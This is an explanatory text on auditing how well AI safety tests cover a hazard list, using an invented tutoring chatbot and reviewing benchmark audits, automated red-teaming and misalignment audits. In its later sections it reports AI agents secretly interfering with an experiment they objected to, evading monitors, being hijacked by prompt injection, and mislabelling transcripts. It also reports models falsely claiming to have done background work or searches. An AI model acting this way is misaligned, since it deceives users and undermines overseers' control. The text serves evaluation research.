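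The tutoring company would need figures for its own pupils, since the people in WildChat were not 13-year-olds doing homework. Even a perfect count of harmful requests would miss the failure at the top of its FMEA table, because the pupil who gave away the guitar made no such request.

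## Mapping existing tests onto a hazard list

Before the tutoring company pays for a new test, it needs to know which hazards its existing tests cover. It can find out with a *coverage audit*, a table with hazards down the side and tests across the top. Researchers have audited whole collections of published AI tests this way, and their results depend heavily on what they put in the table.

### How to carry out an audit

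The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the hazard list, which gives the rows.
2. Fix the set of tests, which gives the columns.
3. Read each test and record which hazards it touches.
4. Have a second person do the same independently, and measure how well the two agree.
5. Decide what a test must do to count as adequate.
6. Report every hazard that no adequate test reaches.

In this small audit of the invented chatbot, 0 means the test does not examine the hazard, 1 means it examines the hazard inadequately, and 2 means it examines the hazard adequately.

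| Hazard | Alert test (400 conversations) | Public privacy benchmark | Set of sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil discloses danger in one message, and no adult knows | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Danger builds up over weeks, and no adult knows | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody reads an alert sent at the weekend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A pupil sees another pupil's secret on a shared tablet | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A pupil relies on the chatbot in place of friends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
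| The chatbot gets sums wrong | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The tests address four of the six hazards (67 per cent) but adequately test only two, so coverage is 33 per cent. The alert test gets a 1 for slow danger because every conversation runs on a new account. The privacy benchmark checks whether a model tells a stranger someone's secret, but the hazard here is that the chatbot mistakes one sister for the other.

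The company should write the rows before it looks at the tests, or it will tend to write rows that the tests already cover. Splitting rows can also change the coverage figure. If the company replaced "gets sums wrong" with separate rows for arithmetic, algebra and geometry, and the set of sums tested all three, coverage would rise from 33 to 50 per cent without any new tests.

Mistakes in the columns usually make coverage look too low. If the school's staff send trial alerts every Saturday and nobody tells the auditor, the weekend row looks empty when it isn't. Anyone auditing a whole field has this problem on a larger scale, because companies keep many of their tests private.

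The coder then has to read the test items, because titles can be misleading. Someone who saw only the word "privacy" might well have given that benchmark a 2 for the shared tablet.

Checking the coder's work is harder than it looks, because most cells in such a table are empty. Suppose two employees each go through 100 tests looking for any that cover the shared tablet. Each picks out two tests, but not the same two. They agree on the other 96, which sounds excellent. Auditors therefore use *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

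kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each say "yes" to 2 per cent of the tests would agree by chance on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08 per cent of them. The two employees agreed on 96 per cent, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.9608) / 0.0392 = −0.02, slightly worse than chance. There was no test that both employees said covers the hazard.

The company could take its bar from the EU's Code of Practice, which sets a quality standard for developers' own tests. The glossary in the Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names three requirements. First, results must be accurate within the test, which requires a large enough sample and keeping test questions out of the training data. Second, they must be a reasonable guide to the model's behavior outside the test. Third, other people must be able to reproduce them.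 The alert test might meet the first and third requirements for slow danger, but it fails the second because real pupils' accounts are not empty.

Finally, the auditor should give the reason for each empty cell. There may be no such test, the auditor may not have looked at private tests, or a test may exist that the auditor judged too weak. These reasons call for different responses, and a zero alone doesn't show which one applies.

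### Bench-2-CoP

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues) audited public benchmarks against the EU's Code in August 2025. Its rows come from the risk factors the Code lists: 13 capabilities, such as hacking or evading human oversight, and nine *propensities*, things a model tends to do, such as inventing facts.

The columns are six benchmarks, which together hold 194,955 questions. The researchers read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and found 23 benchmarks in use. They kept five and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that none of those documents mentioned.

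There were too many questions to code by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Experts first coded a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers tested three models on it. They chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the experts. Its kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which is good agreement by the usual conventions.

On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's questions tested the tendency to *hallucinate*, or state false things as fact, while 31.2 per cent tested reliability and 17.2 per cent tested bias. (A question can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100.) Only 31 questions in the whole collection concerned hacking, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Nor did any test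 for AI systems colluding or coming into conflict with one another.

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks cannot, on their own, show that a developer has met the Code's requirements. That conclusion is right and would be convincing even without the percentages. They also describe the zeros as a blind spot in AI evaluation generally, which is a much larger claim.

### What the zeros describe

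MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, supplied 115,700 of the questions in the audit, or 59 per cent. This total covers every file in MMLU's public release, including 99,842 questions that are meant for training models and that developers do not use when they report an MMLU score. These training questions make up about half of the questions in the audit.

The researchers say they chose benchmarks that could test the Code's risk factors. Yet they left out SecureBio, the only benchmark on their list about dangerous biology, although OpenAI and Anthropic both used it. They explain that they were studying the evidence developers make public, and that they knew of confidential tests by firms such as METR and Apollo Research. However, the public documents included SecureBio but not Humanity's Last Exam.

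Public reports also describe tests that are not reusable benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the public reports of eight developers. It records hacking tests in which a developer varied how much text the model could produce, and weapons tests that gave the model five attempts. Such efforts are meant to draw out a model's full ability, which a multiple-choice question with four answers cannot do. The Code calls for them because a determined criminal would make them too.

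Dedicated benchmarks outside the six also existed for some of the empty rows. RepliBench (2025) uses 86 tasks to test whether an AI agent can copy itself to other computers. SHADE-Arena (2025) tests fairly directly whether agents can evade oversight, by giving them a secret harmful task to complete while a monitor watches.

The zeros are therefore believable for these six benchmarks, most of which test knowledge and reasoning. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a good deal of coding error, and they probably would, since a law exam is unlikely to include a question about self-replication. The zeros give a regulator good reason to reject MMLU scores as evidence about loss of control, but they don't show that nobody tests for these hazards.

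### Checking the coder

The kappa scores are less reassuring for the rarest categories. Going by the model's own labels, the experts' sample of 597 questions had only about a one in ten chance of including any on hacking, and about a one in twenty chance of including any on weapons. The scores show that the model can recognise questions about bias, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it would recognise questions about weapons such as nerve gas.

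The labelling problem is clearer in Humanity's Last Exam. The model labelled 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as tests of whether an AI tends to use its abilities harmfully, and found no such question in any other benchmark. It also gave the hallucination label to exactly 1,852 of the exam's questions. A hard question about mathematics or ancient languages can't reveal a tendency to do harm, so the model probably mislabelled most of the exam. Prandi and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the exam's makers gave harmful behaviour a high priority. Only 30 of the 597 questions the experts coded came from this exam, so even a large error there would hardly have lowered the kappa.

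The headline figure of 61.6 per cent also needs care because it is the plain average of six shares, which range from 7 per cent for the bias benchmark BBQ to 93 per cent for TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. TruthfulQA counts as much in the average as MMLU, which is 146 times as large. Most of the questions with the hallucination label are ordinary factual questions from MMLU. The researchers acknowledge that their method treats any wrong answer to such a question as a hallucination, so it doesn't distinguish a model that doesn't know the date of a battle from one that invents a battle.

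### Is manipulation 88.2 per cent covered?

Prandi and colleagues also estimated coverage of the four risks that every developer must assess under the Code. The Code does not link capabilities and propensities to specific risks, so they made the links themselves and added up the questions. The two right-hand columns below count only the questions labelled with the dangerous capability itself.

| Risk | Questions counted | Stated coverage | Questions on the ability itself | Share of all questions |
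|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 | 0.33% |
| Weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 | 0.009% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 | 0.016% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 | 0% |

Manipulation's total is so high because it includes all 104,640 questions on hallucination and all 56,249 on bias. It also includes 9,502 on handling images and sound, although the researchers call that number highly misleading because most of those questions only describe a picture in words. A question with two labels counts twice.

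None of this has much to do with manipulation in the Code's sense of deliberate distortion. The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so a model that gets a chemistry question wrong is not deceiving anyone. A developer that accepted the 88.2 per cent figure might decide that manipulation needed no further tests, when the better estimate is a third of one per cent.

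The smaller figures are inflated too. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 have the label for misalignment with human intent, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. More than half of the weapons questions have the doubtful label for harmful behaviour, and nearly all of those come from Humanity's Last Exam.

### The categories and the final Code

The category names match the final Code reasonably well. In a summary for clients, the law firm BCLP lists six of the Code's sources of risk: hacking ability, the ability to evade oversight, misalignment with human intent, unreliability, lawlessness and bias. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds hallucination. All seven are among the 22 categories.

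Prandi and colleagues describe the list as things that developers must evaluate. But in the Code, the items are sources of risk, meaning factors that might lead to a systemic risk, alone or with others. Developers consider them when they work out which risks their model poses. BCLP notes that the list is also not exhaustive. A developer could therefore have a test in all 22 rows and still have missed a systemic risk.

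The Code also lists a third group of sources, *affordances*, which are the things a model's surroundings allow it to do. Prandi and colleagues explain affordances but give them no rows, which exam questions could hardly have filled anyway. This group matters most for a product company. In the invented chatbot, it would include both the memory that stores a pupil's secrets and the link to the counsellor's inbox.

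### 210 safety benchmarks in four groups

Bench-2-CoP covered only a few benchmarks designed for safety. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by what people already knew about the risk each one tests.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known, with preset triggers | 170 | ToxiGen measures offensive content with fixed prompts. |
| Anticipated but poorly understood | 33 | GPTFuzz keeps altering prompts to find new ways past a model's safety training. |
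| Well documented elsewhere but neglected in safety testing | 5 | CARNOVEL puts self-driving software in road scenes unlike those it learned from. |
| Entirely unforeseen | 2 | LLMArena has several AI agents interact and compete. |

The scheme comes from risk management, where people call the four groups known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. By this count, 81 per cent of safety benchmarks test for problems that their makers had already described.

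The researchers took some care with the coding. Two of them tried the scheme on ten benchmarks and discussed their disagreements, and a second person then checked every assignment. But they don't report a kappa score for agreement between coders, and the checker could see the first person's answer. Some borderline decisions are also hard to follow. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a web page or an email hijack an agent, yet the researchers put AgentDojo in the anticipated group and InjecAgent in the known group. This may be because testers can add new attacks to AgentDojo, but HarmBench is also in the anticipated group, and it is a fixed set of harmful requests.

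The 81 per cent also describes only the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, not all safety benchmarks. They read until they stopped learning anything new, which took about 160 benchmarks, and then read 50 more to check. This is a good way to find every kind of practice, but not to measure how common each kind is. Their search covered only research papers with the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract, so it would have missed the tests that developers describe in launch reports. They say that their exact counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements.

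### Can a benchmark cover the unforeseen?

The last group is for unforeseen risks, and it is unclear whether its two benchmarks, or any others, can belong there. Someone writing a benchmark's scoring rule has to decide what a bad answer looks like, so they must already have the risk in mind.

One of the two is a 2022 project by Perez and colleagues, who had language models write large numbers of test questions and found, among other things, that models tend to tell users what they want to hear. This may well have been a surprise at the time, but anyone who runs the same questions today is testing for flattery, which has been a known risk for years. In their own table, Yu and colleagues describe the project as a fixed dataset of single questions and answers, like most of the 170 benchmarks in the first group. The label "unforeseen" refers to what happened when researchers built the test and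 is a poor guide to what the test can do now.

LLMArena is a better candidate because its agents react to one another, so they may do things nobody planned for. But its scoring rule still measures only what its designers thought of, so if two agents find a harmful strategy, someone has to read the records to notice it.

A benchmark can't cover unforeseen risks, although building or running one can reveal them. This also makes the count of two less alarming than it looks, because researchers who explore a system without fixed questions seldom publish the result as a benchmark. A company should record its searches for new hazards separately from the coverage table, noting who looked, for how long and what they found. Otherwise it may be tempted to raise its reported coverage by adding a row for "unknown risks".

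Whether a risk is known also depends on the field. Child psychologists would not be surprised that a lonely teenager might come to rely on a friendly chatbot, but an engineer might be. The five benchmarks in the neglected group are useful because they took problems that specialists elsewhere had already documented, such as systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, and treated them as safety problems. Borrowing like this takes little effort, but only five of the 210 benchmarks did it.

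### Benchmarks for AI agents

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, audited 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave when they can use tools. They listed ten risks that the research literature often discusses and recorded whether each benchmark covered each risk mainly, partly or not at all. They also recorded how each benchmark worked.

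Nine of the 40 tests are mainly about risks from several agents interacting, more than for any other risk. Some of the nine test collusion directly, for which Bench-2-CoP had reported no coverage less than a year earlier. Another six are about autonomy and human control, including resistance to being shut down. Some of these tests are newer than Bench-2-CoP, but the two audits' results differ mainly because they looked at different kinds of tests.

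High counts can still hide gaps, and Li and colleagues are good at finding them:

- **Several agents (nine benchmarks).** All nine run in a *sandbox*, an isolated test environment, and give the agents a limited set of tools. None tests how one agent's mistake spreads through a group of agents in real use.
- **Memory (seven).** The six that deal only with memory all test attacks, such as planting false information. None tests ordinary forgetting.
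- **Physical and wider surroundings (three).** All three are about household robots, so damage to online services goes untested.
- **Robustness (none).** Seven benchmarks partly address whether an agent behaves consistently, but none was built to test it.

The memory row would badly mislead the tutoring company, because its seven benchmarks would not help the company find out whether its chatbot's summaries leave out important information. An agent can only keep a limited amount of text in view, so its software regularly replaces older text with a summary. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can drop a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting", and that this has already led to real incidents. In the same way, the invented chatbot's summary of Monday's session could keep the algebra and leave out the skipped lunch.

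Sandboxes let researchers test agents for harms such as fraud without endangering real bank customers, but agents may behave differently when the tools are real. Only five of the 40 benchmarks use real tools in a sealed-off computer or connect to live systems. Li and colleagues argue that more realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour. In OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86 per cent of the tasks where safety was at stake. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time. But the two benchmarks set different tasks, used different agents and came out about two years apart, so realism may explain only part of the difference.

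One author did the coding. Three language models then reviewed all 450 cells (the 40 benchmarks plus five related tools and datasets) and suggested no change to 99.1 per cent of them. Li and colleagues warn that this figure does not measure agreement between independent coders, because the models could see the existing answers and would tend to accept them. Most cells are also empty, so even independent coders would have agreed on a large majority. The search ended in March 2026, before the summer's break-ins, so the audit does not include any benchmarks the break-ins prompted.

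### Two tests in the same row

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks, including both prompt-injection tests. On InjecAgent, ten models resisted all 50 attacks. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time against every model, and almost always against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The coverage table lists both tests in the same row, so a company that looked only at the table might pick whichever was quicker.

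However, the AgentDojo scores may be inverted. Li and colleagues calculated the rate of successful attacks as one minus the benchmark's security score. If the software they used gives a high security score when an attack *succeeds*, the three models that look defenceless resisted nearly every attack. Grok 4.20, which looks the most resistant, would be the least resistant, which would match its poor results on the other three benchmarks.

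This affects one of the study's main findings, that the four benchmarks rank models no more consistently than chance would. The researchers report an agreement of 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings. Recalculating from the rounded scores of the 11 models with complete results gives about 0.2 with the AgentDojo scores as printed and nearly 0.6 with them reversed. Checking a few of the test records would show which version is right, which can't be determined from the printed scores.

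Attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 42 per cent of the time on InjecAgent and either 92 or 8 per cent of the time on AgentDojo. With either AgentDojo figure, the tests disagree about at least this model. Two tests in the same row are therefore not necessarily interchangeable, as with the privacy benchmarks that ranked models differently.

### What developers report

A benchmark is no use to the public if developers don't run it or don't publish the result. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, compares what developers report about their leading models. Nearly all of them publish results on tests of ability such as MMLU, but the chapter says reporting "remains sparse" on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as safety, fairness and factual accuracy.

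According to AI News, most entries in the chapter's table of safety and responsible-AI benchmarks are blank. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether users can trick a model into answering harmful requests. Both models date from late 2025, and developers may report more results for their successors.

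Unlike a zero in Bench-2-CoP, a blank in this table means that a benchmark exists but the developer reported no result for it. As with the release reports that Reuel and colleagues scored, a missing result doesn't show that the developer ran no test. The developer may also have used its own test that isn't in the table. But the general trend in openness gives little reason to assume that unreported tests were run. The chapter also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

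Even a filled entry can make a model look safer than it is. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model that Stanford HAI reports on did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. An auditor who cares about malicious users should score the ordinary version of the test no higher than 1.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

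Each audit counts something different, so comparing their figures doesn't reliably show which part of AI testing has the worst gaps.

| Audit | Rows | Tests or models | What it counts | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prandi and colleagues | 22 risk factors from the EU's Code | 6 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning | Questions | 61.6% on hallucination |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 kinds of risk | 210 safety benchmarks | Benchmarks | 81% on known risks |
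| Li and colleagues | 10 risks from agents | 40 agent benchmarks | Benchmarks, some in more than one row | None mainly on robustness |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible-AI benchmarks | Leading models | Published results | Most entries blank |

The tutoring company could produce the same confusion on its own. Suppose its privacy benchmark has 1,000 questions and its set of sums has 3,000, alongside the 400 conversations. Sums then make up 68 per cent of the company's test questions and 33 per cent of its tests, and they address 17 per cent of the hazards on its list. All three figures are correct, but none shows that the row about lonely pupils is empty.

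Only the third of these figures uses the hazard list as its denominator, as coverage does. None of the four audits reports coverage in that sense. Their main figures show how testers have distributed their effort. Testers could put 90 per cent of their questions into one hazard and still test all the others well, if the remaining 10 per cent were good enough.

The audits are more useful where they find the same gap in different collections of tests. Prandi and colleagues found no benchmark that systematically checked whether a model would give the same answer the next day. Li and colleagues, whose collection shares no benchmarks with theirs, found none built mainly to test consistent behaviour and none that systematically measured how an agent's safety changes over long use. In Yu and colleagues' much larger sample, 143 of the 210 benchmarks test a model on a single exchange. These findings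 do not depend on how anyone weighted the questions, and a few coding errors would not overturn them.

They also suggest that the tutoring company is unlikely to find its test of four-week histories ready-made.

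## Searching for hazards that are not on the list

A coverage audit shows which listed hazards lack an adequate test, but not which hazards are missing from the list. Suppose the tutoring company can afford one more project. It could buy a program that sends its chatbot a million prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, or send two employees to spend two weeks with pupils, parents and counsellors. The program would probably record far more failures, but the employees are more likely to learn of hazards missing from the list, such as the one involving the sisters who share a tablet.

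Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, recommends measuring search efficiency and expansion separately. Search efficiency is how well testers find failures within a fixed set of harms, and expansion is how quickly they bring up kinds of harm that nobody had catalogued. People who confuse the two may see a program outperform human testers on efficiency and conclude that they no longer need human testers.

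### What automated attacks are good at

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find out how it fails. In automated red-teaming, a program, often another language model, writes the attacks, checks the replies and tries again.

Programs are good at finding ways to cause a harm that someone has already defined. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attacks by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, such as tricking a language model into revealing protected information. People who used automation solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6 per cent for people working by hand. Skill may explain some of the gap, since someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about the subject. The designers of each challenge had decided beforehand what counted as success, so a player who found a harm that none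 of the challenges covered would have scored nothing for it.

Newer tools search more widely. *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes an automated attacker for AI agents that work across several online services. The attacker found 192 harmful scenarios in four agents, while two earlier methods found 105 and 27, and it tried about three times as many of the agents' tools as the better earlier method. The total doesn't show how many kinds of harm those scenarios represent. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of six threat categories the attacks reach, and novelty by distance from known prompts. An original prompt that leads to a familiar harm would therefore score well for novelty, while finding a harm outside the six categories wouldn't raise the coverage score.

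*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a program can find new categories. The researchers took 241 exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had a program reword them, without telling it to use the six kinds of rewording they already knew about. Their method was good at picking out rewordings that led to wrong answers, but it found no new, reusable kind of rewording. The study looked only at one model's mistakes on exam questions, so it is weak evidence about whether a program could find new kinds of harm.

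### Instructions set the boundaries

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single risk with its own subcategories. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to ask for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, each at three levels of detail. One model used all 45 versions to attack five other models or copies of itself, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

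In an experiment by Feffer and colleagues, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. They conclude that "Coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery". The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how many kinds of harm came up. It does suggest that broad instructions need not waste effort, since attacks succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1 per cent with a narrower one, and 17.3 per cent with a specific example.

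If the tutoring company asked testers only to "get the chatbot to give harmful advice", a tester who noticed an unread alert might not think it worth reporting. The company would then learn little about alerts from a clean result.

### Cash machines and drug trials

Gaikwad argues that stronger attacks can't make up for hazards missing from the list, and draws on two older fields. One is cryptography, where academics judged systems by their mathematics for roughly two decades. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against banks' cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and criminals exploiting human procedures. Researchers later found that they could also work out a secret key from how long a calculation took or how much current a chip drew, or break a system by provoking hardware errors. The mathematics had not covered these attacks,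 and years of improvement in automated code-breaking had not revealed them.

Medical tests can miss hazards because of who takes part in them. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early-phase drug trials. Even careful analysis of data from men could not show how a drug affected women. Similarly, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

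Gaikwad concludes that AI testing needs evaluators from outside the developers' world. The history supports this, but less clearly than Gaikwad suggests. Dan Boneh, who helped discover the attack that provokes hardware errors, is a cryptographer, so insiders can also add hazards to a list when they look somewhere new. And researchers had documented the problem with pulse oximeters by 2005, but nobody fixed it, so finding a missing hazard isn't always enough.

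The comparison with automated code-breaking is also weaker for today's AI. Unlike a code-breaking program, which contains no information about chips, a language model is trained on text about chips, Yoruba and child psychology, so a tester can ask it what a hazard list leaves out. The argument is strongest against programs that search a fixed list and are scored only on the items in it.

### The probe in six languages

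Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. Gaikwad took harmful requests from HarmBench, which is in English, and used a program to translate them into five other languages. A second, smaller model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped 25 requests for copyrighted text, because a model's inability to write fluent Yoruba song lyrics is not evidence about its safety. That left 75 requests in each language.

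| Language | Unsafe answers to standard requests (of 50) | Unsafe answers to requests with added context (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The model gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in the other languages, or 9.3 per cent, and none in English. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about 13 times in 10,000. This calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests. But the difference is still unlikely to be chance when each language is compared with English separately, request by request. The probability is about 3 per cent for Tagalog and lower for the other languages.

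The labels are a bigger worry, because the grader could have produced the whole difference by wrongly flagging one harmless answer in eleven in the languages it knew less well. No Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind the 24 per cent rate for Yoruba requests with context. False alarms would make the true rates lower than the reported ones, so the results don't establish a lower bound. Gaikwad calls them a lower bound because prompts properly adapted to a local culture tend to expose more failures than machine translations do. The results also come from one small model from 2024, so they don't show how today's leading models behave.

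Even if every label is right, the probe found no new kind of harm, because all 75 requests were already in HarmBench. The English test didn't cover the model's behaviour in Swahili, and the tutoring company's alert test had the same fault when it used only empty accounts. Automation wasn't an obstacle here either, because programs did the translating and grading once a person had thought of trying other languages.

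### Auditing agents

Testers can give an AI system a more open task than working through a fixed list of hazards. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to invent a situation and play the users and tools in it. The model being tested responds as it would to real users, and a third model grades the conversation. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse.

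Petri makes up details that nobody wrote down, but it still starts from a list. According to *Distill to Detect* (2026), it comes with 111 starting instructions and 38 grading scales, all aimed at misaligned behaviour. These defaults tend to miss models with odd hidden preferences, which the researchers wanted to find, so they replaced both the instructions and the scoring. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, but a user with an unusual product still has to write instructions for that product.

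Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri in a more exploratory way. They imagined situations in which an agent's failure could do harm, simulated them, and read the transcripts themselves. They report four kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, an agent in an AI laboratory objected to an experiment it had to run. One model secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and another in 1 of 20, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs.

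Those ten models may not be safer. Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, and a different version might have triggered the same behavior in them. The novelty of the four failures is also debatable. Safety researchers had worried about AI sabotage for years, but a developer with only "deception" on its list might never have tested whether an agent would mislabel a transcript. People still supplied the situations, and Petri made it easy to try many of them.

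Researchers can find out what such agents miss by planting behaviours in models for them to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. Their auditing agent's success varied greatly with the method they used to train in the behaviour. This is a useful check on the agent's skill, but it covers only behaviours that researchers thought to plant.

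### Studying real use

Real users do things that no tester would think of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. The models had no list of failures to look for. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec in these conversations as in others.

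In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, though it couldn't do this, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight replies in a row with the same kind of offer, which was annoying only because it was repeated. Most of the published examples broke a broad existing rule, such as the one on honesty, often in a new way. They are still useful, because a tester who knows only the honesty rule might not think to check for imaginary delivery times.

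A similar search could help the tutoring company find pupils who get more upset as a session goes on. It would probably miss the lonely pupils, who may enjoy every conversation.

Developers can also use old conversations to look for problems before a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. They then used an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI wasn't tracking. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

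The researchers knew of one significant new kind of misbehaviour in that period, which they call calculator hacking: GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues say their audit would have found this before release, but they ran it afterwards, and the fault was fairly common. The method can also find a fault without accurately predicting how often it occurs. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

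An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies found no further new kind of fault. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would catch any fault that appeared at least ten times, which let them rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies. A service that sends a million replies a day could still produce nearly 30 cases daily of a fault just below that rate. Rare disasters are even harder to find, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million.

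Old conversations also can't show what happens when a product gains a new ability. If the tutoring company replayed last year's sessions, it would learn nothing about a memory feature it added this year. It would need a small, closely watched trial. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a trial inside the company, with a model built to work for long periods. Employees who used the model found failures that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

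### Asking people who know other things

Some hazards leave no trace in a transcript, so the developer has to hear about them from people. Gaikwad cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark for which 155 African experts in various fields wrote the queries. UbuntuGuard found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. Gaikwad also cites research linking evaluators' backgrounds to the failures they notice.

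None of this shows how many new kinds of hazard outsiders find per hour compared with engineers or programs. Gaikwad says it would count against the argument if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do. The six-language probe doesn't include that comparison.

Inviting outsiders won't help much if they work from the company's own list. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which argues for public red-teaming, notes that red teams often use formal lists of harms to organise their attacks. The tutoring company could instead give the chatbot to a school nurse, a foster parent and a few pupils for a week, then ask what happened that they didn't like before showing them any categories. A pupil might mention that her brother reads her sessions aloud at dinner. The company should also approach people who have never complained, because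 complaints and incident reports miss those who don't know where to send them.

### Estimating what two teams missed

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much is missing from a list, though no search can show that the list is complete. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) explains how software security teams can do the same with flaws. One team looks for flaws and leaves them in place, and another team then searches the same code.

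Suppose two teams look for hazards in the tutoring chatbot without talking to each other. Team A finds 20, Team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team A therefore found 10 of Team B's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards that exist, the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, so about five remain. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If only eight hazards were on both lists, the total would be 37.5 and about ten would remain. The estimate also depends on which hazards are counted as matching. For the STPA and FMEA analyses of a car's brakes, the formula gives 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36 hazards, if 13 hazards match, but 42 if only 11 do.

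The calculation assumes that a hazard Team A finds is no easier for Team B to find than any other. That is unlikely if the engineers on both teams have the same training. In this invented case, 60 hazards really exist, and both teams are much better at finding the familiar ones.

| Hazards | Number that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to engineers | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
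| Unfamiliar to engineers | 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 15 | 9.9 |

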